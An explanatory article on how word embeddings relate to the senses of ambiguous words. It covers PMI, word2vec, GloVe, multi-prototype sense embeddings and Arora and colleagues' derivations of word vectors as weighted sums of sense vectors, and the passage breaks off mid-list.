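# Word embeddings as weighted sums of word-sense vectors

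## Word vectors and the problem of words with several meanings

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, typically 300, that represents a word. A program computes these vectors from a large body of text, called a corpus, using only which words occur near each other, so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have used word vectors for search, translation, question answering and many other tasks.

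An ordinary word embedding has one vector per spelling, even when a spelling has several meanings. For example, "tie" can mean a strip of cloth worn round the neck, a drawn match, or a fastening. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that the single vector for such a word is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had, and that a standard algorithm can approximately recover those separate vectors.

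### Counting neighbours

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Church and Hanks quoted that line in their 1990 paper, *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, and proposed a way to measure how strongly words are associated. One of their examples was "bank", which appears near "money", "loan" and "robbery", and also near "river", "swim" and "boat".

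Word vectors start from counts of how often each word in a corpus appears within a fixed window, say five words, of each other word. The table below gives invented counts for four words and four possible neighbours. The score in brackets after each count is explained below the table.

| | collar | goal | knot | the | all neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tie | 16 (3) | 8 (2) | 8 (2) | 60 (0) | 1,000 |
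| shirt | 32 (4) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 60 (0) | 1,000 |
| referee | 2 (0) | 32 (4) | 2 (0) | 60 (0) | 1,000 |
| rope | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 32 (4) | 60 (0) | 1,000 |
| all words | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |

By raw count the closest companion of "tie" is "the", which is useless, since "the" is a close companion of everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the count with what chance would produce:

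PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) ]

Here P(x, y) is the share of all recorded pairs that consist of x and y, and P(x) and P(y) are the shares that include each word. "Tie" is in 1,000 of the million pairs and "collar" is in 2,000, so if the two were unrelated, they should appear together about 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. They appear together 16 times, eight times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 8, which is 3. "Tie" and "the" should appear together 60 times and do, so their PMI is 0. A negative PMI would mean that two words appear together less often than chance predicts.

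Values from real text follow much the same pattern. In a 15-million-word sample of news-agency text, Church and Hanks got 10.7 for "doctors" and "nurses" and 0.96 for "doctor" and "with". As a rough rule, they found pairs above 3 interesting and most pairs below 3 uninteresting. They ignored pairs that occurred five times or fewer, because the ratio is unstable when counts are very small.

### From a long row to 300 numbers

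A row of PMI values is already a vector, but a very long one, with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. Tengyu Ma, who co-wrote the word-sense paper with four others, used a vocabulary of 60,000 words in his 2016 lecture slides. The usual step is to compress each word's vector to only 300 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words' vectors is as close as possible to their PMI. (The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so (1, 2) and (3, 4) give 3 + 8 = 11.) The fit is loose, with an error that Ma put at 17 percent.

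The method that made word vectors popular trains a model to predict words instead of building the table. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained two very simple models this way. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) predicts a word from the words around it, and skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. Both are known as word2vec, after the accompanying software.

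Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave skip-gram a cheaper training procedure, negative sampling. Every word has two vectors, v for when it is the word in the middle and u for when it is a neighbour. Whenever x occurs near y in the text, the program adjusts the numbers to increase

log σ(u_y · v_x) + Σ log σ(−u_z · v_x)

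where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over a few words z that the program draws at random. In effect the real pair's dot product goes up, and the dot products with the random words go down. Two to five random words per real pair are enough on a large corpus, while small ones need between five and twenty. After a billion words or so of this, the vectors show a good deal of structure that nobody asked for. Take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain", add "France", and the nearest word is "Paris".

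Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, went back to the count table. Their method looks for vectors such that

v_x · u_y + b_x + b_y ≈ log (count of x with y)

The two b terms are single numbers, one per word, that account for how common each word is. The fit ignores pairs that never occur together, gives rare pairs little weight, and gives full weight to pairs that occur at least 100 times. The model fits logarithms because ratios of probabilities carry the meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", whereas for "fashion" the ratio was 0.96. A logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, which is easy to express with vectors.

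These methods are more alike than they look. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly learns vectors whose dot products reproduce the PMI table, shifted by a constant. So whichever method produced the vectors, their dot products represent logarithms of how often words occur together.

### Angles, sums and spans

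The usual measure of how similar two word vectors are is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 50 / (5 × 10) = 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0.

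A weighted sum multiplies each vector by a number, its weight, and adds the results. Suppose the clothing sense of "tie" had the vector (1, 0) and the drawn-match sense had (0, 1). With weights 0.8 and 0.6, the sum is (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine is 0.8 with the clothing sense and 0.6 with the match sense, so it is fairly close to both, even though the cosine between the two senses is 0.

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all their weighted sums, including those with negative weights. A single vector spans a line. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the whole plane, so every two-dimensional vector is a weighted sum of them, and a two-dimensional example makes the claim about word senses look more trivial than it is. In 300 dimensions, two vectors still span only a plane, and a vector pointing in a random direction has a cosine of about 0.08 with the nearest vector in that plane. If the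 vector for an ambiguous word lies almost in the plane of its two sense vectors, chance is a very poor explanation.

### What counts as a sense

Linguists distinguish homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, from words with several related meanings. "Bank" is the standard example of a homonym, because the side of a river has no connection with a place that lends money. The meanings of "tie" are related, because people fasten neckties with a knot. In its broad sense, "polysemous" describes both kinds of word, since it covers any word with several senses.

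For a method that works only from neighbouring words, whether two meanings are related matters less than whether they appear near different words. Arora and colleagues made this point about "tie" in the July 2016 revision of their preprint, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The garment and the physical act are related, but the words around them differ. In this line of work, a "sense" is therefore a distinct distribution of neighbouring words, meaning how likely each word is to appear nearby.

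Senses distinguished by their neighbouring words need not match those in a dictionary. A dictionary may list the bank as a company and the bank as a building separately, although much the same words surround both. It may also use one entry for a prisoner's "cell" and a monk's "cell", although the first appears near "warden" and "inmate" and the second near "abbey" and "prayer". Co-occurrence counts cannot separate two dictionary senses that have the same neighbours.

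### Conflation or a weighted sum

Before 2016, the common view was that the meanings of a word like "tie" blur together in its single vector and can't be separated. Iacobacci, Pilehvar and Navigli (2015) wrote in *SensEmbed* that word embeddings are "by their very nature unable to capture polysemy", because they conflate a word's different meanings in a single representation. The 2016 preprint quoted them as typical of the general feeling. The table above illustrates their reasoning. Training pools the evidence from every occurrence of "tie", and nothing in the resulting row of scores marks "collar" as belonging to one meaning and "goal" to another. Iacobacci and colleagues and several others tried to solve this by learning a separate vector for each sense.

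Arora and colleagues accepted that the vector is a mixture and disagreed about what kind. Imagine that someone went through the whole corpus by hand and relabelled each "tie" as tie1 (clothing), tie2 (drawn match) or tie3 (fastening), and then trained the embedding with these as three different words. The three resulting vectors are the sense vectors. The Linearity Assertion is the claim that the ordinary vector, trained on the unlabelled text, satisfies

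v_tie ≈ α1 v_tie1 + α2 v_tie2 + α3 v_tie3

with weights α that are not negative. If this is right, "conflated" is too pessimistic a word. Each sense still contributes its own direction to the total, and the task becomes one of finding the directions, for which Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 "discourse atoms" shared by the whole vocabulary.

At first sight, there are two good reasons to doubt the equation. The first is that counts add up across senses, but vectors follow the logarithms of counts. The number of times "tie" occurs near "goal" is the total for tie1, tie2 and tie3, but the logarithm of a total is not the total of the logarithms. The second comes from earlier work on adding word vectors. Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "Russian" plus "river" lands near "Volga River". They explained that adding two vectors multiplies the two words' neighbour probabilities, which works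 like a logical AND because the sum favours words that are likely near both. An ambiguous word needs something more like OR, since "tie" occurs near clothing words or near football words but seldom near both at once. On that account, a plain sum looks like the wrong operation for combining senses, so the Linearity Assertion needs its own argument and experiments.

The claim also changed slightly between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint appeared on 14 January 2016 and was revised on 21 July 2016; the journal version was published in 2018 in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*. Both abstracts describe the senses as lying "in linear superposition" within the embedding, meaning that the embedding is a weighted sum of them. According to the 2016 abstract, simple sparse coding, the algorithm behind the discourse atoms, can recover the senses. In 2018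 Arora and colleagues claimed only that it recovers vectors that "approximately capture the senses". They had explained this success in the preprint with their earlier mathematical model, and in the journal version they used a variant of that model. Models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word have since replaced static embeddings like these, which give each word one vector regardless of the sentence.

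## Learning a separate vector for each sense

Relabelling every "tie" by hand as tie1, tie2 or tie3 was a thought experiment, since nobody could do it for a corpus of a billion words. Several groups of researchers used a program to do something close to this. The program collects the passages in which a word occurs, groups similar passages, and computes one vector for each group. A model that stores several vectors per word is called a multi-prototype embedding. Arora and colleagues described this kind of clustering as an approximation to their thought experiment, so they and the other researchers were looking for much the same vectors, but they disagreed about whether finding them requires going back to the text.

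### Sorting the contexts of a word

Schütze (1998), in *Automatic Word Sense Discrimination*, established the basic procedure. A word vector records how often the word occurs near certain other words. In his small example, "judge" occurs 300 times near "legal" and 75 times near "clothes", so its vector is (300, 75), while the vector for "robe" is (133, 200). A context vector represents one occurrence of the ambiguous word by summing the vectors of the surrounding words, with less weight for words that occur in many kinds of documents. The program then groups the context vectors into a preset number of clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a sense vector. To decide which sense of "suit" a new sentence uses, the program computes the sentence's context vector and picks the nearest sense vector.

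Adding word vectors lets the program group passages that have no words in common. A passage with "judge" and a passage with "statute" both get context vectors that point in a direction associated with law, because the two words have similar neighbours elsewhere in the corpus.

Schütze trained the system on 17 months of New York Times text and tested it on two other months, using ten real ambiguous words and ten pseudowords. An experimenter makes a pseudoword by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated expressions, such as "heart disease" and "reserve board", with one new token, and so knows the correct sense of each occurrence. With two clusters per word, the best version of the method picked the right sense 98.6 percent of the time for pseudowords and 80.8 percent for real words. Always guessing the more common sense of the real words would have scored about 64 percent. Real words are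 harder partly because some of their senses, such as the verb "train", can appear in text on almost any topic, while the railway sense of "train" tends to appear with recognisable vocabulary.

Schütze also wrote that the word vector for "suit" is the sum of its two senses and therefore lies between the legal and clothing directions. His vectors hold counts, so the counts for each sense add up to the counts for the word, which would not be true of their logarithms. He concluded that telling the senses apart requires going back to the individual contexts.

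### Comparing words that have several vectors

Reisinger and Mooney (2010), in *Multi-Prototype Vector-Space Models of Word Meaning*, used the clusters to measure how similar two words are. They thought a single vector per word was bound to fail at this. "Club" is similar to both "bat" and "association", but those two words are not similar to each other. The distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third (the triangle inequality), so if a single point for "club" is close to both words, they can't be far from each other.

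The seriousness of this problem depends on how close the vectors have to be. If "club" has a cosine of 0.9 with both "bat" and "association", their cosine with each other is at least 0.62, which is far too high for unrelated words. But if the two cosines are 0.7, "bat" and "association" can be at right angles. Even a word with five unrelated senses, all at right angles to each other, can have a cosine of 0.45 with each of them. By comparison, the cosine between two random directions in 300 dimensions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.06. A single vector can therefore be recognisably near several unrelated meanings, although the triangle inequality prevents it from being very close to all of them.

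For each occurrence of a word, Reisinger and Mooney recorded the words in a ten-word window around it. They sorted these records into K clusters with an algorithm based on cosine similarity, and stored the K cluster centres, π_1(w) to π_K(w), as the word's prototypes. With K = 1 this gives an ordinary single vector. They compared two words, w and w′, in two ways:

AvgSim(w, w′) = (1/K²) Σ_j Σ_k cos(π_k(w), π_j(w′))

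MaxSim(w, w′) = max over all j and k of cos(π_k(w), π_j(w′))

AvgSim averages the similarity over all pairs of prototypes, and MaxSim uses only the most similar pair. Suppose each word has K = 2 prototypes, and the three dimensions stand for sticks, organisations and animals. "Club" has the prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and "bat" has (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both clusters for "association" are about organisations, so both its prototypes are (0, 1, 0).

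| Pair | The four cosines | AvgSim | MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| club, bat | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| club, association | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| bat, association | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxSim allows "club" to be very close to two words that have nothing in common with each other, which the triangle inequality rules out when each word is a single point. But one bad cluster can make two unrelated words seem similar. When the words appear in sentences, a variant called AvgSimC gives more weight to the prototypes that fit the sentence, and MaxSimC uses only the most likely prototype of each word.

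Reisinger and Mooney tested this on WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the model ranks the pairs exactly as people do and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On Wikipedia text with tf-idf weighting, which favours distinctive neighbours over common ones, a single prototype scored 0.53. With AvgSim, five prototypes scored 0.69 and twenty scored 0.76. But the gain depended heavily on the weighting. With another standard weighting, based on the chi-squared test, one prototype scored 0.54, twenty scored 0.56, and fifty scored 0.52.

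AvgSim equals a single dot product between the average of one word's prototypes, each scaled to length 1, and the average of the other's. This is because a cosine is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, and averaging the dot products over all pairs gives the dot product of the averages. In the example, the averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "club" and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for "bat", and their dot product is 0.25, as in the table. So once the clusters exist, one vector per word, a weighted sum of its prototypes, is enough to reproduce the score of 0.76 exactly. Keeping the senses apart during the comparison therefore can't explain the improvement. A likelier explanation is that an ordinary vector gives every occurrence the same weight, so common uses outweigh rare ones, whereas AvgSim gives every cluster the same weight, however small. MaxSim, which does keep the senses apart, performed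 about as well as AvgSim with fewer than ten clusters and got worse as the number grew.

An experiment with human raters gives better evidence for separate vectors. Reisinger and Mooney showed people an ambiguous word in a sentence and two near-synonyms, one chosen by a single-prototype model and one by a multi-prototype model, and asked which was closer in meaning. When the sentence used the word's most common sense, the raters had no significant preference. When it used a rarer sense, such as the prison sense of "cell", they preferred the multi-prototype model's choice. A single vector mostly reflects the most common sense, so without the sentence as context it is unlikely to produce a synonym for a rarer one.

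### Relabelling the corpus and training again

Reisinger and Mooney's prototypes were long lists of weighted counts. Huang, Socher and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Word Representations via Global Context and Multiple Word Prototypes*, applied the idea to short learned vectors, and their method is the closest to the thought experiment. First they trained ordinary embeddings of 50 numbers per word on Wikipedia, with a neural network that learned to tell the real next word from a random one. Then, for every occurrence of an ambiguous word, they took a weighted average of the vectors of the five words on either side and sorted these averages into ten clusters. Finally they replaced each occurrence with a label for its cluster, such as bank1 or bank2, and trained vectors for the labelled words.

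The model always stores ten sense vectors for each such word, along with the cluster centres it uses to choose among them. In a new sentence, it averages the vectors of the surrounding words and gives each sense a probability that falls with the distance from this average to that sense's centre. Some of the sense vectors separate a word's meanings as intended. For "bank", the nearest neighbours of one vector were "corporation", "insurance" and "company", and those of another were "shore", "coast" and "direction".

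Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings for 2,003 pairs of words shown in sentences, so that models could be tested on the sense in use. Their own model's correlation with these ratings rose from 0.586 with one vector per word to 0.657 with ten vectors per word and AvgSimC. But with tf-idf vectors like Reisinger and Mooney's, using multiple prototypes lowered the correlation from 0.625 to 0.605. When they tried the clustering algorithm from the earlier work, they got only 0.315. The benefit of multiple prototypes evidently depends on how well the clustering works, and a method that works with one kind of vector may fail with another.

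Training everything twice is slow. *sense2vec*, a 2015 paper on a competing method, lists this among the approach's drawbacks, along with the extra work of clustering. Huang's model took a week to learn multiple vectors for about 6,000 words.

### Choosing senses during training

*From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) distinguishes such two-stage methods from joint training, in which the program sorts the occurrences and learns the vectors at the same time. *Efficient Non-parametric Estimation of Multiple Embeddings per Word in Vector Space* (Neelakantan, Shankar and colleagues, 2014) presents a joint method based on skip-gram. The model stores one global vector, K sense vectors and K cluster centres for each ambiguous word, where K is usually 3.

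Suppose the program reaches "tie" in a sentence about a jacket. It averages the global vectors of the nearby words and picks whichever of the three senses of "tie" has the cluster centre with the highest cosine similarity to that average. It then makes the usual skip-gram adjustment to that sense's vector and leaves the other two unchanged. The chosen sense's cluster centre also moves slightly, because it is the average of all the contexts assigned to it so far. Since the program uses only the neighbours' global vectors, it doesn't have to work out the senses of "jacket" and "wear" before choosing a sense for "tie".

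In a second version of the model, the number of senses can grow. A word gets its first sense when it first occurs, and another whenever the cosine between the current context and every existing centre falls below a threshold. Neelakantan and colleagues set the threshold at −0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. "Plant" got four senses. Huang's model had to give it ten, and one of those had the neighbours "vine", "mute", "chalcedony", "quandong" and "excrete". Training was also much faster than for Huang's model, though slower than for ordinary skip-gram. With 300 numbers per vector, it took five hours, compared with an hour and a half for skip-gram.

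With AvgSimC, the three-sense model reached a correlation of 0.693 on the word pairs in sentences, while ordinary skip-gram vectors of the same length scored 0.652. The model's score dropped to 0.573 when it used only the likeliest sense of each word. Apparently it often chose the wrong sense, and combining the senses made them useful. Like AvgSim, AvgSimC combines them through what amounts to a weighted sum of each word's sense vectors, but its weights depend on the sentence.

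Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, replaced the fixed threshold with a rule that also takes account of how common each sense is. The rule is called the Chinese Restaurant Process, after a story in which each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a preference for the crowded ones, or starts a new table. For an occurrence of the word w,

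P(existing sense z) ∝ N_z × P(z | context)

P(new sense) ∝ γ × P(w | new sense)

N_z is the number of earlier occurrences that the program assigned to sense z, P(z | context) measures how well z fits the context, and γ controls how readily new senses appear. Because ∝ means "is proportional to", the program scales the results to add up to 1 and then draws a sense with those probabilities. Suppose it has assigned "tie" to the clothing sense 90 times and to the match sense 10 times, and P(z | context) is 0.1 for clothing and 0.5 for match. Multiplying N_z by P(z | context) gives 9 and 5. If the value for a new sense is 1, the probabilities are 60, 33 and 7 percent. The match sense fits the context five times as well, but the clothing sense is still more likely because it has been assigned nine times as often.

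Li and Jurafsky stored a global vector for each word and as many sense vectors as the process created. To represent a word in a sentence, they either used the vector of its most likely sense (the greedy method) or averaged its sense vectors, weighted by their probabilities. On the word pairs in sentences, averaging scored 0.670, compared with 0.664 for the greedy method and 0.646 for ordinary skip-gram. They remarked that averaging still gives each word one vector that mixes its senses, but in proportions that suit the context.

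### Clusters that are not senses

All these methods produce clusters of contexts, which may not correspond to senses of the word. Reisinger and Mooney wrote that they "do not assume that clusters correspond to traditional word senses". For example, one of their clusters for "position" had the neighbours "intensity", "winds", "hour" and "gust". It came from reports about hurricanes, but dictionaries don't list a separate sense of "position" for hurricanes.

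They also checked this against ratings of how similar different uses of the same word are. The correlation between these ratings and the similarities of the matching prototypes was only 0.04, yet the same kind of prototypes had improved the scores on WordSim-353. Reisinger and Mooney suspected that the finer distinctions reflect useful aspects of meaning even when they aren't senses. They may well be right, but then a good similarity score is poor evidence that a model has found the senses.

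Later models also split one meaning into several senses. Of the four senses that Neelakantan's model found for "plant", one had neighbours such as "seeds" and "pollen", and another had the Latin names of plant families, although these differ only in style of writing and not in meaning. Separately, Arora and colleagues noted that the words nearest to a raw cluster centre are sometimes meaningless for that sense.

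### What the separate vectors cost

Splitting a word's occurrences leaves fewer examples for each vector. If a word occurs 1,000 times and one of its senses accounts for 5 percent of them, that sense's vector is learned from 50 passages, even if the clustering is perfect. Reisinger and Mooney found that as K grew, some prototypes represented little more than outliers. The problem is manageable when K is small. Neelakantan and colleagues extended their three-sense model from about 6,000 words to the 30,000 most frequent, and its score on the word pairs in sentences hardly changed.

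The researcher also has to choose K, and no single value suits every word. According to Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, about 83 percent of the 155,000 words in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, have only one listed sense, although frequent words tend to have more. Reisinger and Mooney avoided choosing a single value by pooling the prototypes from clusterings with eight values of K, from 2 to 100. The pooled prototypes scored 0.77 on WordSim-353, about the same as the best single K, but this method uses 194 prototypes per word. Models that let the number of senses grow don't need K, but they still need a threshold or a value for γ, which determines how finely the program divides the meanings.

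More vectors also mean more numbers to learn and store. Ordinary skip-gram has two vectors per word, or 600 numbers if each vector has 300. Neelakantan's three-sense model has seven vectors, or 2,100 numbers, for each word it splits.

The most important drawback for the comparison with sparse coding is that each word's senses are learned in isolation. When the program sorts the contexts of "tie", it doesn't use what it has learned about "shirt" or "jacket". The finished vectors can still be close, because they all lie in the same space, but the model doesn't record that the clothing sense of "tie" belongs with those words. It also can't use evidence from better-documented words on the same topic to learn a rare sense. Reisinger and Mooney acknowledged this weakness and suggested sharing information between similar words. Arora and colleagues presented their discourse atoms, which the whole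 vocabulary shares, as an answer to that suggestion.

Pelevina, Arefyev and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Word Embeddings*, took a different approach and built each sense vector from the ordinary embeddings of other words. They took the 200 nearest neighbours of a word such as "table", linked similar neighbours in a network, split the network into clusters, and averaged the word vectors in each cluster. One vector for "table" then lay near "column" and "grid", and the other near "stool" and "tray". This method needs no second pass through the corpus, but it can only find senses that show up among the neighbours. They noticed that the neighbours often belong to the dominant sense even when the corpus has plenty of examples of the others.

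Li and Jurafsky tested whether sense vectors improved performance on practical tasks. In labelling words by part of speech, ordinary vectors of 50 numbers gave an accuracy of 92.5 percent, and averaged sense vectors of the same length gave 93.8 percent. Doubling the length of the ordinary vectors gave 94.0 percent. Adding sense vectors at that length raised accuracy to 95.2 percent, but ordinary vectors of 300 numbers reached 95.4 percent. In judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, sense vectors made no significant difference. Li and Jurafsky suspected that an ordinary vector already contains information about a word's distinct senses "in a mixed and less structured way", and that a neural network trained on such vectors can extract the relevant parts.

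## Two derivations of the weighted sum

Li and Jurafsky suspected that an ordinary word vector already contains the word's senses in mixed form. Arora and colleagues twice derived a weighted sum that gives the proportions, first in July 2016 and then, by a different argument, in the 2018 journal version. The weights from the two derivations differ little for a word's main sense, but they differ by a factor of about five for a sense that accounts for a tenth of the word's occurrences.

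### A topic that drifts through the text

Both derivations build on a model of how text arises, which the same five researchers had published earlier. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, treated a text as the output of a random process. At each position there is a discourse vector c, of length 1, whose direction stands for the current topic. The process picks a word w at random with probability

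P(w | c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v_x) over every word x in the vocabulary. Dividing by Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then c takes a small random step and the process picks the next word. Words whose vectors point roughly along c get most of the probability, and because c moves slowly, words near each other in the text come from nearly the same topic. The model ignores grammar completely.

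Suppose there are only four words, with the vectors (2, 0) for "shirt", (0, 2) for "goal", (−2, 0) for "enzyme" and (0, −2) for "violin". When c is (1, 0), the four exponentials are 7.39, 1, 0.14 and 1, so Z_c is 9.52 and "shirt" has a probability of 0.78. When c points halfway between "shirt" and "goal", Z_c falls by less than 10 percent, to 8.71. Without "enzyme" and "violin", Z_c is 8.39 when c is (1, 0) but only 1.14 when c is (−1, 0). So Z_c stays roughly constant as the topic changes only if the word vectors spread out in all directions.

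This even spread, or isotropy, is the model's main assumption. Arora and colleagues assumed that each word vector has a random direction and a random length within limits, and proved that Z_c is then very close to a constant Z for almost every c. In the blog post *word embeddings 2* (2016), Arora wrote that colleagues in linguistics find the assumption counterintuitive, since they are used to fine-grained structure in word meanings. But the proof needs Z_c to be nearly constant only for almost all c, and vectors that form local clusters can satisfy that.

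Once Z_c is constant, the rest is short. If x and y are next to each other, nearly the same c produced both, so their joint probability is the average over all c of

exp(c · v_x) exp(c · v_y) / Z² = exp(c · (v_x + v_y)) / Z²

In d dimensions, if every direction of c is equally likely, the average of exp(c · u) is about exp(‖u‖² / 2d), where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Taking logarithms gives

log P(x, y) ≈ ‖v_x + v_y‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

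log P(x) ≈ ‖v_x‖² / 2d − log Z

and subtracting log P(x) and log P(y) from the first line leaves

PMI(x, y) ≈ v_x · v_y / d

Levy and Goldberg had found this relation between dot products and PMI for skip-gram, but their proof works only if the vectors can have any number of dimensions. The random-walk model gives the relation for vectors with 300 dimensions.

The middle equation also predicts that more frequent words have longer vectors. On Wikipedia, the correlation between the squared length of a word's vector and the logarithm of the word's frequency was 0.75. The theory also explains why the fit to PMI is loose even though the equation for joint probability has an average error of only 5 percent. PMI is what remains after most of the joint probability cancels, so errors of the same size are larger relative to it.

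### Working out the topic from the words

For the 2018 derivation, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora and colleagues changed the assumptions about topics. Each window of n words now has one discourse vector c, which comes from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Here Σ is a matrix and not a summation sign. It describes how much topics vary in each direction, so some kinds of topic can be commoner than others. The vector c can also have any length, and a longer c produces larger exponentials, so the constant Z becomes

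Z_c ≈ Z exp(‖c‖²)

The proof estimates c twice, from one word and from a whole window, and then equates the two. With only one dimension, c and v_w are ordinary numbers and Σ is a variance, λ. Bayes' rule makes the probability of c given the word w proportional to the probability of c beforehand times the probability of w given c:

exp(−c² / 2λ) × exp(c v_w − c²) = exp(c v_w − c² (1 + 1/2λ))

This is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where c = v_w / (2 + 1/λ). The formula for many dimensions has the same shape, with I for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged:

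average of c given w ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

Every further word in the window contributes another exponential of the same kind. With all n words, the estimate is

average of c given the window ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_n)

Now collect every window that contains w, estimate c from each whole window, and average the estimates. By a standard rule of probability, the result must equal the estimate from w alone. Let u_w be the average context vector of w, which you get by averaging the word vectors in each window and then averaging over the windows. The sum of n vectors is n times their average, so

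(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w ≈ n (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ u_w

and therefore

v_w ≈ A u_w, where A = n (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹

This is Theorem 1. It means that a word's vector is its average context vector after a linear transformation that is the same for every word.

### What the matrix A does

If the coordinate axes line up with Σ, then A simply multiplies each coordinate by a number. For an axis along which topics have variance λ, that number is

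(n + 2nλ) / (1 + 2nλ)

The factor by which A multiplies a direction lies between 1 and n, and is smallest where λ is large. So A shrinks the directions of common topics relative to the others. For example, suppose windows have ten words and there are two axes, a very common direction with λ = 5 and a clothing direction with λ = 0.1. A multiplies the first by 110/101, or about 1.09, and the second by 12/3, or 4. If the average context vector of "shirt" is (3, 1), its cosine with the clothing axis is 0.32. Multiplying by A gives (3.27, 4), which raises the cosine to 0.77.

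This is because w is itself one of the n words in each of its windows. Along an axis where topics hardly vary, the other words cancel out and leave w's own vector divided by n, so A has to multiply it by nearly n to restore it. Along an axis where topics vary a lot, the neighbours already tend to point the same way as w, so the average needs little correction.

In real text the common directions belong largely to function words. When Arora and colleagues fitted A to real vectors, the direction it shrank most had "with", "as" and "the" among its nearest words. The word "access" shows the effect on individual senses. They took 1,000 random Wikipedia passages containing the word and sorted the passages' average vectors into five clusters. The words nearest to one cluster's centre were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they multiplied that centre by A, the nearest words were "access", "accessible",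 "allowing" and "provide". Every English passage is full of function words, which shift every average towards their own vectors. This explains why clustering methods sometimes give sense vectors with meaningless neighbours.

Theorem 1 also holds in the original random-walk model, but there A leaves every direction unchanged, because all topics are equally likely. With real vectors, A does change directions. The cosine between a word's vector and its average context vector was 0.58 without A and between 0.94 and 0.96 with it. However, Arora and colleagues fitted A by regression, so their result is good evidence that some linear transformation connects contexts to word vectors, but it doesn't test the formula for A or the Gaussian walk behind it.

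### Averaging the contexts of an ambiguous word

Given Theorem 1, the weighted sum takes one more step. Suppose "tie" occurs f1 times in its clothing sense and f2 times in its drawn-match sense. The windows that contain "tie" are then a mixture of clothing windows and match windows, and the average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages:

u_tie = f1/(f1 + f2) × u_tie1 + f2/(f1 + f2) × u_tie2

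This is plain arithmetic and holds exactly, just as the average height in a school is the average for each class weighted by class size. A is linear and the same for all words, so multiplying both sides by it turns each average context vector into the corresponding word vector:

v_tie ≈ f1/(f1 + f2) × v_tie1 + f2/(f1 + f2) × v_tie2

This is Theorem 2, in which each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences. The theorem covers two senses, but the argument works for any number of senses, related or not. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) restates it for "bank" and notes that the sense vectors don't need to be at right angles. The sum comes from averaging over text, not from the model having to save space, which matters when comparing it with superposition in neural networks.

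### Merging two words in the PMI table

The derivation in the July 2016 preprint starts from PMI. Let w1 and w2 be two words, with w1 occurring r times as often as w2, and replace both with a new word w. For any neighbour y, the counts add up:

PMI(w, y) = log [ (P(w1, y) + P(w2, y)) / ((P(w1) + P(w2)) P(y)) ]

If y occurs near w1 and practically never near w2, the second term in the numerator drops out. The only change is that the denominator has grown by a factor of 1 + 1/r, so

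PMI(w, y) ≈ PMI(w1, y) − log(1 + 1/r)

For a neighbour of w2 the denominator has grown by a factor of 1 + r, and

PMI(w, y) ≈ PMI(w2, y) − log(1 + r)

With r = 9 and logarithms to base 10, the neighbours of the common word lose 0.05 and those of the rare word lose 1. The vectors inherit these losses. In his slides, Ma gave the resulting weights as

α = 1 − c1 log(1 + 1/r) for the common word

β = 1 − c2 log r for the rare word

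with c1 and c2 as constants. He noted that β stays above 0.1 even when r is 100, and summed this up as "Rare meaning is not swamped, thanks to the log!"

Getting from the two PMI formulas to a weighted sum of vectors takes three simplifications:

- No neighbour has anything to do with both words, and a neighbour of one never occurs near the other.
- All of a word's neighbours are about equally strongly associated with it. Subtracting the same amount from each is then the same as multiplying them all by one number. If some associations are much stronger than others, the weak ones shrink proportionally more and the row changes shape.
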